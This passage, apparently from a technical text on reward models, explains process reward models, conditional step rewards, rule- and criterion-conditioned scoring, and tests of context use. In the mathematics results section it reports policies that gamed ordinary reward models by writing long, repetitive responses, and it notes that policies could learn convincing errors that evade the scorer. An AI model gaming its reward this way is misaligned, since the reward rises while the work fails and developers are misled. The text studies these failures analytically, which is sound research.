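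GUI-OWL became more lenient with the full record, which doesn't fit this explanation. The prompts also differ in their instructions, since only the one with the full record asks the judge to look for redundant steps and the first error. That difference alone could make a judge stricter. A controlled test would change only the record.

The full record is also available only after the run has ended. A developer can use it to filter finished runs or calculate rewards for training, but a scorer that guides an agent while it works can use only the steps taken so far. Some evidence may be missing from both records. In one task, the agent had to compress an image to under 600 KB, and no screenshot showed the file size.

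*CUARewardBench* gets more reliable verdicts by combining three judge set-ups and accepting a verdict only when all three agree. For judging steps, the combination uses both the truncated and the full record. Its "good" verdicts on steps were right 81.7% of the time and its "bad" verdicts 85.1%, but the published rates imply that about 55% of steps got no verdict. Nobody has yet shown that training an agent on only the steps that got a verdict works better.

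### Process reward models

A written solution to a math problem is also a chain of steps. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, using the question and the earlier steps as context, so its scores can show where a solution fails.

Because human labels for every step are expensive, many developers estimate them. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) describes the common Monte Carlo method. A language model completes the partial solution several times, and the step's label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. If six out of eight do, the label is 0.75. The PRM learns to predict these labels with binary cross-entropy.

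Their own method avoids most of this computation by measuring how much a step raises a language model's probability of the correct answer relative to wrong answers. It reduced labelling time by 84%, and the resulting PRM scored 58.8 instead of 38.8 on PRMBench, a test of step-level scoring. Both methods depend on the model that produces the labels. For example, a strong model may correct a wrong step when it completes the solution, so the step still gets a high Monte Carlo label.

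### Predicting the first wrong step

In the conditional reward modelling of Zhang and colleagues, z is the first step at which the solution enters a state from which it can no longer reach the correct answer. At each step t, the model predicts

h(t) = Pr(z = t | z ≥ t)

This is the chance that step t goes wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The chance that the solution is still right after step t is a product:

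S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The reward for a step is the change in the logarithm of this probability:

r(t) = log S(t) − log S(t − 1) = log(1 − h(t))

Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model predicts h = 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10.

| Step | h(t) | Chance that the solution is still right, S(t) | Reward, log(1 − h(t)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.950 | −0.051 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.665 | −0.357 |
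| 3 | 0.10 | 0.599 | −0.105 |

The rewards add up to −0.513, which is the logarithm of the final probability. The step that reduces the chance of success the most gets the lowest reward. A step can't earn more than zero, so a brilliant step and a harmless one get about the same reward.

Training uses whole solutions with a label for the final answer. If the answer is correct, the loss is −log S(T), where T is the number of steps, which is 0.513 in the example. If the answer is wrong, the loss is the sum of −log(1 − S(T)), which lowers the predicted chance of success, and −log of the probability that the first error occurred at the labelled step. If that was step 2, the probability is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, and the total loss is 0.912 + 1.255 = 2.17. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still counts as having no wrong step.

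An ordinary PRM might score the same three steps 0.95, 0.70 and 0.90. Its training doesn't connect these numbers to the chance that the whole solution is correct, so the developer needs a separate rule for combining them. Zhang and colleagues used the lowest score, 0.70, for the PRMs in their comparison. Under that rule, a solution with ten steps that each score 0.90 gets the same score as a solution with one such step. The conditional model multiplies the ten probabilities and gets 0.349, which makes sense if every step carries a real risk of error. However, multiplying also means a small constant error in h penalises long solutions.

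The derivation uses potential-based reward shaping, a 1999 result about adding intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best under the task's own reward. When no program checks the final answers, there is no such reward, and the policy maximises log S(T), the reward model's own estimate. The formula therefore can't rule out reward hacking, and the claim of resistance to it depends on the experiments.

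### Results on mathematics and reward hacking

Zhang and colleagues trained their model and the main alternatives on the same set of mathematical solutions with step labels. One alternative, PQM, learns to rank the steps within a solution.

When each reward model picked one of several finished solutions, the gains were small. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the conditional model picked a correct solution from 32 candidates 56.6% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary PRM, a difference of seven problems. With eight candidates, the ordinary PRM did better, with 54.2% against 53.0%.

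The advantage was larger in beam search, where the reward model scores unfinished solutions and the software continues only the best ones. With 7-billion-parameter reward models and 100 samples, the conditional model reached 64.1% on MATH500, while the best alternative reached 61.1%. On Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese exam problems, they reached 48.4% and 43.8%. Beam search compares different partial solutions, so it makes sense that a score with a consistent meaning helps more here.

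The position of the first error was essential in training. Without it, accuracy with 128 candidates was 38.2%, lower than the 44.8% from choosing the most common answer. Adding the position for 10% of the available solutions raised accuracy to 47.6%, and adding it for half of them raised accuracy to 55.0%. A developer can therefore annotate fewer solutions, but can't train this model well from final answers alone.

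For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues started each policy from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The verifier in the table is a program that compares final answers with known answers. PURE is an earlier method that values a step by the lowest reward still to come.

| Reward during training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6 | 10.0 |
| PQM | 72.0 | 13.3 |
| PURE, without a verifier | 76.0 | 26.6 |
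| Conditional model | 77.8 | 43.3 |
| Verifier only | 76.2 | 30.0 |
| Conditional model and verifier | 80.4 | 33.3 |
| PURE and verifier | 82.4 | 23.3 |

The conditional model did better than the other reward models without needing known answers during policy training, and about as well as the verifier on MATH500. The AIME result, which looks much more impressive, comes from only 30 problems, so 43.3% is 13 correct answers and 30.0% is nine. Adding the verifier to the conditional model lowered the number of correct answers to ten, which suggests that chance plays a large part.

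With the ordinary PRM and PQM, rewards rose quickly during training while accuracy fell. The policies had learned to write very long responses that repeated phrases such as "Sum of the first 9 terms:" over and over. The policy trained with the conditional model didn't do this, and its accuracy kept improving.

The signs of the rewards offer a partial explanation. An ordinary PRM gives every step a positive score, so a policy can collect more reward by adding steps. A conditional reward is never positive, so extra steps can't raise the total. But sign can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on the logarithms of the ordinary PRM's and PQM's scores, and these failed too, by producing very short responses. When they replaced log(1 − h) with 1 − h in the conditional model, responses also became very short, although those rewards are positive and should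 favour longer ones. So both the prediction target and the logarithm seem to matter, but it isn't fully clear why.

These results are evidence of resistance to reward hacking only for one starting policy and one set of training problems, where the main form of hacking was repetition. A policy could still learn to write convincing errors that the reward model fails to detect.

The method also suits mathematics better than computer use. In mathematics, one wrong line often ruins everything after it, but most of a computer-using agent's mistakes are not final. The agent can open the wrong menu, close it and carry on. The model should give such a step a low h, so the reward would hardly distinguish a wasted click from a useful one. For agents, it may be better to predict how each step changes the chance of success, which can rise or fall.

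## Adding written criteria, system prompts and user profiles

A prompt can leave open which of two responses is better. Pitis and colleagues cite 65% agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.30), which limits the accuracy of any reward model whose only context is the prompt, however much data it learns from. Even a model that always picks the response most annotators prefer will match a randomly chosen annotator at most 77% of the time. It reaches 77% if annotators disagree equally often on every pair, but only 65% if they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

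Annotators disagree partly because they fill in missing information differently. Pitis and colleagues use a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances. Many judgements about responses are not basic, because more information about the user could reverse them. Ziegler and colleagues had already suggested in 2019 that labelling tasks could describe the most important missing information.

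If a text z supplies this information, the score becomes r((x, z), y), and the network and the loss can stay the same. But the training data must include cases where z changes which response is better, since z can affect a ranking only through h, the part of the score that measures how well a response suits its context. A written criterion therefore becomes useful when the standard varies between records. The forum user's ratings all follow one standard, so adding it to every record would teach the network very little.

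### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind put written rules into a reward model's input when it built Sparrow, a dialogue agent that could search the web before answering. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) lists 23 rules for Sparrow, such as not pretending to have a human identity. The researchers showed each participant one rule, asked them to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then had them record whether Sparrow had followed it.

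With these labels, the researchers trained a classifier that takes a dialogue and a rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule at any point in the dialogue. They fine-tuned it from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to answer Yes or No. One classifier covers all the rules. If the dialogue comes before the rule in the input, the software can process the dialogue once and reuse the result for every rule.

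Raters agreed more when judging violations of specific rules (0.53) than when judging general harm (0.37), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The rule-conditioned classifier had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for a general classifier. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random violation a higher score than a random non-violation, so guessing gives 0.5. With half the data, the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.69, so the rule-conditioned classifier trained on half the data still beat the general one trained on all of it.

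Sparrow also had an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons. To choose among eight candidate responses, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* combines the two models as follows:

R = σ(p − p̄) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is the response's preference score, p̄ is the average preference score on validation data, and qᵢ is the probability that the response follows rule i. The second factor is the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a single violation lowers it less as the number of rules grows.

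Suppose there are 23 rules, and one response has an average preference score and certainly follows all of them, so its combined score is 0.5. Another response has a preference score half a point higher and certainly follows 22 of the rules, but has only a 1% chance of following the other one. Its combined score is 0.622 × 0.819 = 0.509, so the software would choose the response that almost certainly breaks a rule. A developer who wants the rules to be hard limits should instead reject any response whose probability of following any one rule is too low.

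The classifier's outputs are probabilities, so its scores for different rules share a common scale. Scores from a model trained on comparisons may not be comparable across rules, because the context offset can change with z as well as x. If such a model gives a response 3 for clarity and 1 for accuracy, the response isn't necessarily clearer than it is accurate.

### One system prompt for each kind of preference

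Preferences can also conflict between domains. A detailed answer is usually more helpful, but it is more harmful if the request is dangerous. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes a single "conditional reward model" steered by system prompts, which avoids the extra memory and training time of the separate reward models used for Llama 2. The team started from a chat model because it had already learned to follow instructions.

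The training data contained up to 2.4 million preference pairs from fields such as dialogue, poetry, summarisation, code and mathematics. During policy training, the software adds the appropriate system prompt to each query and response before the reward model scores them. The policy does not receive this prompt, so it has to learn the preferred behaviour from the scores.

Most of these pairs are easy, and Cai and colleagues changed the Bradley-Terry loss to give them less weight. If P = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) is the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice, the new loss is

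L = −(1 − 2 max(0, P − ½))² log P

When the model ranks a pair wrongly, P is below ½, the factor in front of the logarithm is 1, and the loss is the usual one. When the ranking is right, the factor shrinks as P grows. In the earlier example, where the scores were 2.0 and 0.5, P is 0.818 and the loss falls from 0.201 to 0.027. If the annotator had preferred the other response, the loss would be 1.70 under either formula. The reversed pair therefore has 63 times the loss of the correctly ranked one, compared with 8 times under the plain loss. This focuses training on difficult pairs, but mislabelled pairs also look difficult, so the method probably needs fairly clean labels.

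A second term keeps every score between −5 and 5:

L_range = −[log(r + 5) + log(5 − r)]

Cai and colleagues multiply this term by 0.02 before adding it to the loss. It is smallest at a score of 0 and barely higher at 4, but grows without limit as the score approaches 5. It is meant to give different reward models similar score ranges, so that the developers don't have to adjust the policy training settings for each one. Unlike the ranking loss, the term depends on individual scores, so it also weakly limits the context offset.

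InternLM, the project behind the model, published RewardBench scores of 80.6 for the version with 1.8 billion parameters, 86.6 for 7 billion and 89.5 for 20 billion. According to the model card, the testers left out the conditional system prompts to make the comparison fair. These scores therefore don't measure whether the conditioning works.

In a more relevant test from the technical report, Cai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same data mixture with and without the system prompts.

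| Test data | Without system prompts | With system prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpful (base) | 73.26 | 75.10 |
| Anthropic, helpful (online) | 64.45 | 66.98 |
| Anthropic, harmless | 72.48 | 73.19 |
| OpenAI summaries | 68.25 | 75.37 |
| Reddit replies | 69.24 | 75.76 |
| Mathematics (PRM800K) | 72.11 | 77.18 |

The system prompts helped on every dataset, but they helped least on harmlessness. The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was a main reason for introducing them. The larger gains on summaries and Reddit replies may mean that the prompts mostly help the model distinguish the datasets' labelling standards. That is useful, but none of these tests scores the same two responses under two system prompts, so they don't show that changing the prompt reverses a ranking when it should.

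### Splitting the error into two parts

Pitis and colleagues give a theoretical reason for making z explicit. They assume that the value of a response depends on the user's intent, which the prompt reveals only in part. Let Δ_z be the true difference in value between two responses when the added context is z, and let Δ̂_z be the difference between the reward model's scores. If the true added context is c and the developer guesses ĉ, then

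|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The left side is the total error. On the right, |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| is the error the reward model would make if it received the true context, and |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ| is the change in its output caused by the wrong guess. The inequality follows from adding and subtracting Δ̂_c inside the left side's absolute value and applying the triangle inequality.

Suppose a doctor asks a medical question, and the technical response is better than the plain one by 2.0. Given the true context, "the user is a doctor", the reward model estimates the difference as 1.6. But the developer has guessed "the user is a patient", and given that context the model estimates −1.0. The total error of 3.0 is the sum of the prediction error, 0.4, and the effect of the wrong guess, 2.6. The developer could remove most of the error by asking who the user is. A model that ignored z would give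 the same estimate for either context, say 0.3. The wrong guess would then add no error, but the prediction error would be 1.7, and better information about the user would not reduce it.

When several contexts are possible, the reward model can average over them. If p(z | x) is the true probability of each context and p̂(z | x) is the estimated one, the bound becomes

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z | x) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|

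where Δ and Δ̂ are the averages and both sums run over the possible contexts. Suppose 30% of the people who ask the question are doctors, for whom the difference is 2.0, and 70% are patients, for whom it is −1.0. The true average is −0.1, slightly in favour of the plain response. If the model estimates 1.6 and −1.2 and assumes that half the users are doctors, its average is 0.2, and it picks the technical response. The bound allows an error of 0.26 from prediction and 0.56 from the guessed proportions. The actual error is only 0.3, because some of the individual errors cancel, but it is enough to reverse the ranking.

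How specific z is determines whether it is harder to guess z or to predict the preference given z. With no z, there is nothing to guess, and all the error is prediction error. If z contains the preferred response itself, prediction is trivial, but guessing z is as hard as writing that response. Pitis and colleagues expect a smooth trade-off between these extremes. The inequality holds for any choice of z, so it can't show that adding z will reduce the total error. Adding z reduces the error only if the reward model responds correctly to z and someone can supply z.

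### Preference pairs that reverse

Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets to measure how well reward models respond to the context z. Each item has one prompt, two responses and two contexts that reverse which response is preferred, so a scorer that ignores z gets exactly half of the comparisons right. Without z, the models they tested scored between 49% and 52%.

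In one item, the prompt is for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response mentions vitamin C, fibre and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada, and the other discusses sales and supply chains. The first is better under a criterion of nutritional facts and history, while the second is better under a criterion of economic impact. The dataset also expresses each criterion indirectly through a scenario, in this case a student writing for a nutrition class or a student preparing for a business competition.

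Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo for nearly every step of the construction:

1. They collected 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer.
2. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two specific criteria and a good response to match each one. The criteria had to come from different categories instead of being opposites such as "short" and "long".
3. GPT-4 Turbo then checked the items, with instructions to expect most of them to fail. About 32,000 passed.
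4. For each criterion, it wrote a scenario of up to 100 words that implied the criterion without stating it, and then checked the scenarios too.
5. If only one half of an item passed, the researchers dropped the whole item.

This left 10,167 paired samples for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts in common. In a blind check of 100 comparisons for each version, the researchers agreed with the labels 97% of the time on criteria and 95% on scenarios.

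They then fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model built from Mistral. The input is an instruction containing z, followed by the conversation and the response. The training data contained one randomly chosen criterion and one randomly chosen scenario from each item, plus 13,333 ordinary preference pairs. These pairs had no criterion, so the researchers gave them a generic one such as "Overall quality" or "N/A". This should help the model score sensibly when nobody supplies a criterion.

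| Test | Mistral, without z | Mistral, with z | Fine-tuned Mistral, with z | GPT-4 Turbo, with z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR criteria | 51.0 | 86.7 | 98.5 | 90.1 |
| RPR scenarios | 51.0 | 74.9 | 96.2 | 74.8 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 51.6 | 67.9 | 78.7 | 64.0 |
| Preference Bench | 89.4 | 91.5 | 91.9 | 86.0 |

The original Mistral model was fairly good at using an explicit criterion but did worse with scenarios, where it had to infer what the user wanted. Fine-tuning nearly removed that gap.

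The 98.5% overstates what the model can do, though. The training and test items came from the same process, and Pitis and colleagues accepted easy items to avoid ambiguous ones. In the pizza item, a scorer can find the right response just by matching words such as "nutritional" and "economic". Multifaceted Bench is a better guide because it comes from other researchers and uses whole system prompts as z. The fine-tuned model scores 78.7% there, well above the original model's 67.9%, but it is still wrong about one time in five. The RPR data are also synthetic, single-turn and mainly English, so they don't show how well the method works with real users or long conversations.

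On Preference Bench, z makes little difference because one response is usually better under any criterion. Training on such data teaches a model little about using z. When Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 40,000 samples from the matching training set, its accuracy on Multifaceted Bench fell from 67.9% to 64.1%. Fine-tuning on the smaller RPR mixture instead raised it to 78.7%. Developers who collect criterion-conditioned data have reason to check how often the criterion changes the label, because a large dataset in which it rarely does may be worse than no extra data.

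The method also improved a smaller reward model, built from Gemma with 2 billion parameters. Its score rose from 76.1% to 96.8% on the criteria and from 59.7% to 68.1% on Multifaceted Bench, about the same as the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model before fine-tuning.

### Criteria that models ignore

Pitis and colleagues also tried two extreme criteria on ordinary preference data. Under the "nonsense" criterion, responses should be nonsensical and ratings random, so agreement with the original labels should be about 50%. Under the "negative" criterion, responses should be bad examples and the scorer should rate poor ones higher, so agreement should be well below 50%.

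| Scorer | Nonsense, Chatbot Arena | Nonsense, Preference Bench | Negative, Chatbot Arena | Negative, Preference Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 66.7 | 80.8 | 64.8 | 50.5 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 53.5 | 54.2 | 51.8 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 54.3 | 73.8 | 69.8 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8 | 49.3 | 39.3 | 30.9 |

Llama 3 Instruct (8B) agreed with the original labels on 86.5% of the Preference Bench pairs even when the criterion asked for the opposite. The fine-tuned Mistral model followed the reversed criterion much better there, but not on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with human preferences. It agreed with those preferences 77.2% of the time without a criterion and 51.8% of the time when told to prefer the opposite. A complete reversal would have given about 23%, so the instruction seems to have weakened the model's usual preferences without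 reversing them.

The nonsense results are harder to interpret because the criterion combines two different requirements. A scorer that takes "the response should be nonsensical" literally will prefer the less sensible response and fall below 50%. This may be why Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 28.9% on Preference Bench. The negative criterion is a clearer test, although real users will rarely ask for bad answers.

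### Where the criterion comes from

For existing preference data, someone has to write z afterwards. Pitis and colleagues wrote a one-sentence criterion for each part of RewardBench, for example that the code should be correct and free of bugs. Adding these criteria raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 83.8% to 87.1%. They took very little work to write, but the researchers knew what each part was meant to test. A developer knows this only when the application is similarly well defined.

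For Chatbot Arena, where every conversation is different, GPT-4 wrote the criteria. When it saw only the prompt and the two responses, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.1%. When it also saw which response the user had preferred, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but this isn't a realistic estimate of performance because the criterion can reveal the label. The small gain without the label suggests that, for ordinary chat, guessing what the user wanted is a bigger problem than scoring the responses once that is known.

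*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* reports a similar result with written principles. The tested models barely improved when they used principles they had generated themselves. The researchers then had GPT-4o generate principles and kept only those that led to rewards matching the correct labels. Compared with self-generated principles, the filtered ones raised accuracy on the Chat Hard part of RewardBench from 75.9% to 77.8% for one model and from 64.0% to 68.0% for another. These gains show how much good principles can help, but the filter needs the correct labels, so it can't find such principles for a new, unlabeled prompt.

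### Profiles inferred from a user's choices

A user's earlier choices may be more informative than a single prompt, because the same tastes apply to many requests. A profile is a z that stays the same across one user's prompts. Pitis and colleagues tested this with five synthetic users. They drew samples from the RPR data, chose a preferred response in each at random, and had GPT-4 Turbo describe a person who might have made those choices. They dropped profiles that gave inconsistent answers and kept five that differed substantially from one another. GPT-4 Turbo then labelled the test set while playing the role of each user.

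Next, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new profile based on between 2 and 32 of a user's choices. The fine-tuned Mistral model used that profile to predict the user's other choices.

| User | No profile | From 2 choices | From 8 | From 32 | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 2 | 78.0 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 89.2 | 91.8 |
| Profile 3 | 31.3 | 55.5 | 66.9 | 76.4 | 81.5 |
| Profile 5 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 67.2 |
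| Average of all five | 52.8 | 63.7 | 69.6 | 76.2 | 80.3 |

On average, two choices gave about 40% of the benefit of the true profile, and 32 choices gave about 85%. The gains varied a lot between users. Profile 2 describes a user who values precise and accurate information, which the model tends to prefer anyway, so there was less to gain. Without a profile, the model was wrong about Profile 3 more than two-thirds of the time, and a few examples corrected most of those errors. For Profile 5, even the true profile gave only 67.2% accuracy.

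Real users would probably be harder to predict. The test pairs were built so that each response is better by some reasonable criterion, so every choice shows something about the user's taste. In ordinary use, many choices only show that one response was wrong or badly written. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the profiles, made the users' choices and inferred the profiles from those choices, so the test doesn't include the inconsistency of real people. When GPT-4 Turbo scored the responses one at a time using the true profiles, it matched its own labels only 73.8% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the fine-tuned model.

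A written profile has a practical advantage over a vector of numbers learned for each user, because the user can read and correct it. Researchers are now also building this kind of personalisation into judges. *E-GenRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for shopping agents, cites P-GenRM, a personalised generative reward model from the ICLR 2026 conference.

### Principles and rubrics in newer reward models

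*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng et al., 2025) trains a judge to follow any principle a developer writes. The judge takes a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, and writes its reasoning, a score for each response and a ranking. Scoring the whole list at once avoids the many separate comparisons that most judges need. An earlier system, SALMON, was designed for a similar purpose, but its developers didn't release the reward model or its training data.

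The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. They trained the judge with reinforcement learning, using a reward weighted 0.85 for accuracy and 0.15 for correct formatting. The accuracy part penalises some mistakes more than others. For example, if the true scores of three responses are 5, 2 and 1, the judge loses more reward for reversing the first two than for reversing the last two.

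They also built a benchmark, RABench, from 50 of the principles. Ten language models wrote responses meant to follow each principle, and four other models scored and ranked them. An algorithm then looked for the longest ranking that enough of the four judges (three, for example) supported. Two people checked every result and agreed on its validity 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. The final set has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 preference pairs.

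Yu and colleagues report that existing reward models generalise poorly to new principles and that RewardAnything does much better. But RABench tests this less directly than RPR does, because the models wrote new responses for each principle. The same responses don't appear under a different principle with the ranking reversed, so a scorer that ignores the principle can still beat chance by recognising generally good responses.

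Independent results are more mixed. In NVIDIA's *RLBFF* comparison, RewardAnything was the one judge whose accuracy depended heavily on the order of the responses. NVIDIA's own Yes/No scorer lost most of its JudgeBench advantage over the ordinary reward model when it had to use one principle for every part of the test, so much of the benefit came from choosing the right principle for each part.

A rubric extends this idea from one principle to a list of criteria, often written for a single prompt. For a medical question, it might require the response to name the likely causes, mention warning signs and advise when to see a doctor. The scorer checks each item, and the developer combines the results into one reward. The separate checks show which requirements a response failed, but the developer still needs a way to set the weight of each item.

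*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes several ways to produce rubrics automatically. Rubrics as Rewards derives them from expert answers or other strong references. Rubric-ARM alternates between training a model that writes rubrics and training a judge that applies them. OpenRubrics compares a preferred response with a rejected one and writes down what distinguishes them. This method can inherit faults from the preference data. If annotators favoured long answers, for example, length may become a written requirement.

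Rubrics can also change during a task. *AdaPRA* (2026) uses a judge for data science agents that receives rubrics as input, applies them to the agent's actions and output files, and can revise them. A fixed rubric may miss a problem that becomes visible only halfway through an analysis. But if the judge can revise the rubric, the developer needs to keep each version, because two scores are comparable only if they used the same one.

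### Who decides what counts as good

A reward model that follows z gives a lot of power to whoever writes z. A developer can reverse a ranking by editing a sentence, whereas changing the standard in an ordinary reward model usually means collecting thousands of new labels from many annotators. A company could describe its commercial interests as a criterion for helpfulness without the annotators ever knowing. Even well-intentioned writers may not know enough to choose good criteria. DeepMind (2022) called Sparrow's rules preliminary and said that better ones would require input from experts, including policy makers and social scientists.

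Ordinary reward models also depend on someone's assumptions, but nobody writes them down. If a prompt doesn't say whether the user is a doctor, each annotator guesses, and the reward model learns a mixture of their guesses. The training method also determines how conflicting preferences are combined. Pitis and colleagues cite work showing that standard Bradley-Terry training in effect uses the Borda rule, a voting method that ranks options by how often they win comparisons.

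This rule can favour a majority with weak preferences over a minority with strong ones. Suppose 60% of users prefer response A by 3 points and 40% prefer response B by 6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 57% of all comparisons favour A, so an ordinary reward model learns to score A higher. But the average difference in value is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6, which favours B. If the two groups appear as separate contexts, the developer can see the conflict and choose how to resolve it, or give each group the response it prefers.

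The reply is right that leaving out the criterion doesn't make a score neutral. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because it is easier for one person to control a sentence in a system prompt than a large group of annotators. Writing the criterion down makes it easier to challenge only if the people affected can read it. They also need evidence that the model follows it, since some models in the negative-criterion test scored against their instructions. A developer can address both problems by publishing the criteria and having people who didn't write them check a sample of the scores.

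## Testing whether the score depends on the context

A reward model can often identify the better response from length or style alone, so high accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show that it uses the context. A developer can check whether it does by scoring the same pairs with different contexts.

### Four runs on the same pairs

The check needs a few hundred test pairs from contexts that the model didn't see in training, and four runs:

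1. Score both responses with their full context.
2. Remove the context but keep the template's markers, so that the input still has a familiar format.
3. Replace the context with one from another record, chosen at random, and compare the model's choices with the original labels.
4. Edit one fact in the context so that the other response becomes the better one, and reverse the label.

Suppose a traveller asks how to get to Heathrow, and one response describes the train to Heathrow while the other describes the train to Gatwick. Changing "Heathrow" to "Gatwick" in the question reverses which response should be preferred, while the rest of the question and both responses stay the same.

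The table shows invented accuracies for three reward models on 400 pairs.

| Context | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Removed | 72% | 56% | 70% |
| From another record | 73% | 51% | 54% |
| One fact edited, label reversed | 27% | 69% | 48% |

The two models' results in the first row are too similar to tell them apart. Model A makes nearly the same choices whatever the context contains, so its scores depend almost entirely on the responses. Its 27% in the last row is what we would expect if it kept its original choices after the labels were reversed. Model B's accuracy depends on having the right context, and most of the edits change its choices.

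Model C is the hardest to interpret. It uses the context when there is one, since a wrong context ruins its accuracy, but it does almost as well without any, probably because it can infer the question from the responses. It also misses many of the edits, so it may match topics better than details. A developer who ran only the removal test would think it neglects the context and confuse it with Model A.

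Accuracy somewhat above 50% with another record's context isn't necessarily a fault. Even when neither response answers the question, it is reasonable to give a higher score to the one that is clear and correct in itself.

In the removal run, accuracy may fall simply because the model was trained with contexts and has never scored a response without one. A cleaner response-only baseline is a second reward model trained and tested without any contexts, which measures how accurately the better response can be identified from the responses alone. If that baseline reaches 72% and the full model 74%, the test pairs can hardly show whether the full model uses the context, and the developer needs different pairs.

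With 400 pairs, an accuracy of 74% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, but comparing two runs pair by pair is more precise. If removing the context turns 20 right choices into wrong ones and 12 wrong choices into right ones, accuracy falls by 2 points with a standard error of about 1.4.

### A context-only baseline for ratings

A reward model trained on ratings needs another check, because it can lower its error by learning which contexts tend to get high ratings. The developer trains a small model on the contexts and ratings, without the responses, and measures how much of the variation in held-out ratings it explains. If the small model explains 25% and the reward model explains 30%, most of the reward model's predictive accuracy may come from the contexts alone.

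A context-only model can explain at most the share of variation in human ratings that lies between prompts, and this share varies a lot between datasets. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimated it for HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, which both rate helpfulness from 0 to 4. The share was 26% in HelpSteer's validation data and about zero in HelpSteer2's.

A quicker test for a reward model that is already trained is to give every prompt the same reply. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." and compared its score on each prompt with the average score of the real responses to that prompt. The rank correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.40 across the seven reward models they report, so the prompt alone predicted only a modest part of a model's scores.

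The forum user may have only one response per context, and so no pairs to test. The replacement test still works because it needs only each response's own context and a few wrong ones. A response rated 2 should score higher with its own context than with the wrong ones. Responses rated 0 are less useful because they didn't suit their own context either.

### Removing the start of a conversation

Dou and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF and then removed more and more of each context, beginning at the start of the conversation.

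| Context removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| First 50% | 71.9% |
| First 90% | 68.5% |
| First 97% | 61.8% |

The researchers conclude that the model has learned a shortcut and often relies mainly on the response, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. In a context of 300 tokens, the last 10% is 30 tokens, which is enough to hold many final questions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o which parts of the context mattered for judging the responses, the parts it identified were also most common near the end. A person who saw only the last question could probably judge most of the pairs too.

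The drop between the last two rows is further evidence of this. Removing the first 90% of the context lowered the result by 3.5 points, and removing the next 7% lowered it by another 6.7. A model that ignored the context would have shown no drop at either step. This one evidently uses the end of the conversation and rarely depends on the rest.

But much of the model's accuracy still comes from the responses. Guessing gives 50%, and with only 3% of the context left, the model keeps more than half of its advantage over guessing. That could be a fault in the model or a property of HH-RLHF, where one response is often better whatever the user asked. A response-only baseline trained on the same pairs would help separate these explanations.

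Dou and colleagues also measured how the model distributes its attention across the input when it computes the score. The context received little, but in most layers more in total than the response did. The start marker and the end marker after the context received between 60% and 89% of the attention. Because that end marker follows the context, its vector can carry information about the context, and so can the vectors of the response tokens. Low direct attention to the context is therefore weak evidence that the score doesn't depend on it.

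Another of their attention measurements has a similar problem. They report that the model pays more attention to the context on pairs it judges correctly, but the plotted values add up to about 1 for both correctly and incorrectly judged pairs. The values can show where in the context the attention goes, but not how much attention the context gets overall.

The edited contexts are better evidence. In one conversation about switching to a plant-based diet, a response about meal planning scored 3.06. When the researchers changed the conversation so that the user asked how to reduce their environmental impact, the same response still scored 2.91. In another, a list of gaming laptops scored 1.52 when the user asked for laptops "suitable for everyday office work" and 2.36 when the user only asked for a few more laptops. Dou and colleagues count this as a failure too, because the user had said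 earlier that the laptop was for work. The model failed to use the earlier turns, but its score did change with the last question.

To measure how common the problem is beyond these two conversations, a larger test used scenarios from the Reasonable Preference Reversal data, where changing the scenario reverses the preference. The model kept its original preference in 81% of cases. At least one ordinary reward model does better. The 74.9% that Pitis and colleagues reported for their Mistral model before fine-tuning means that it judged both halves correctly for at least about half of the items.

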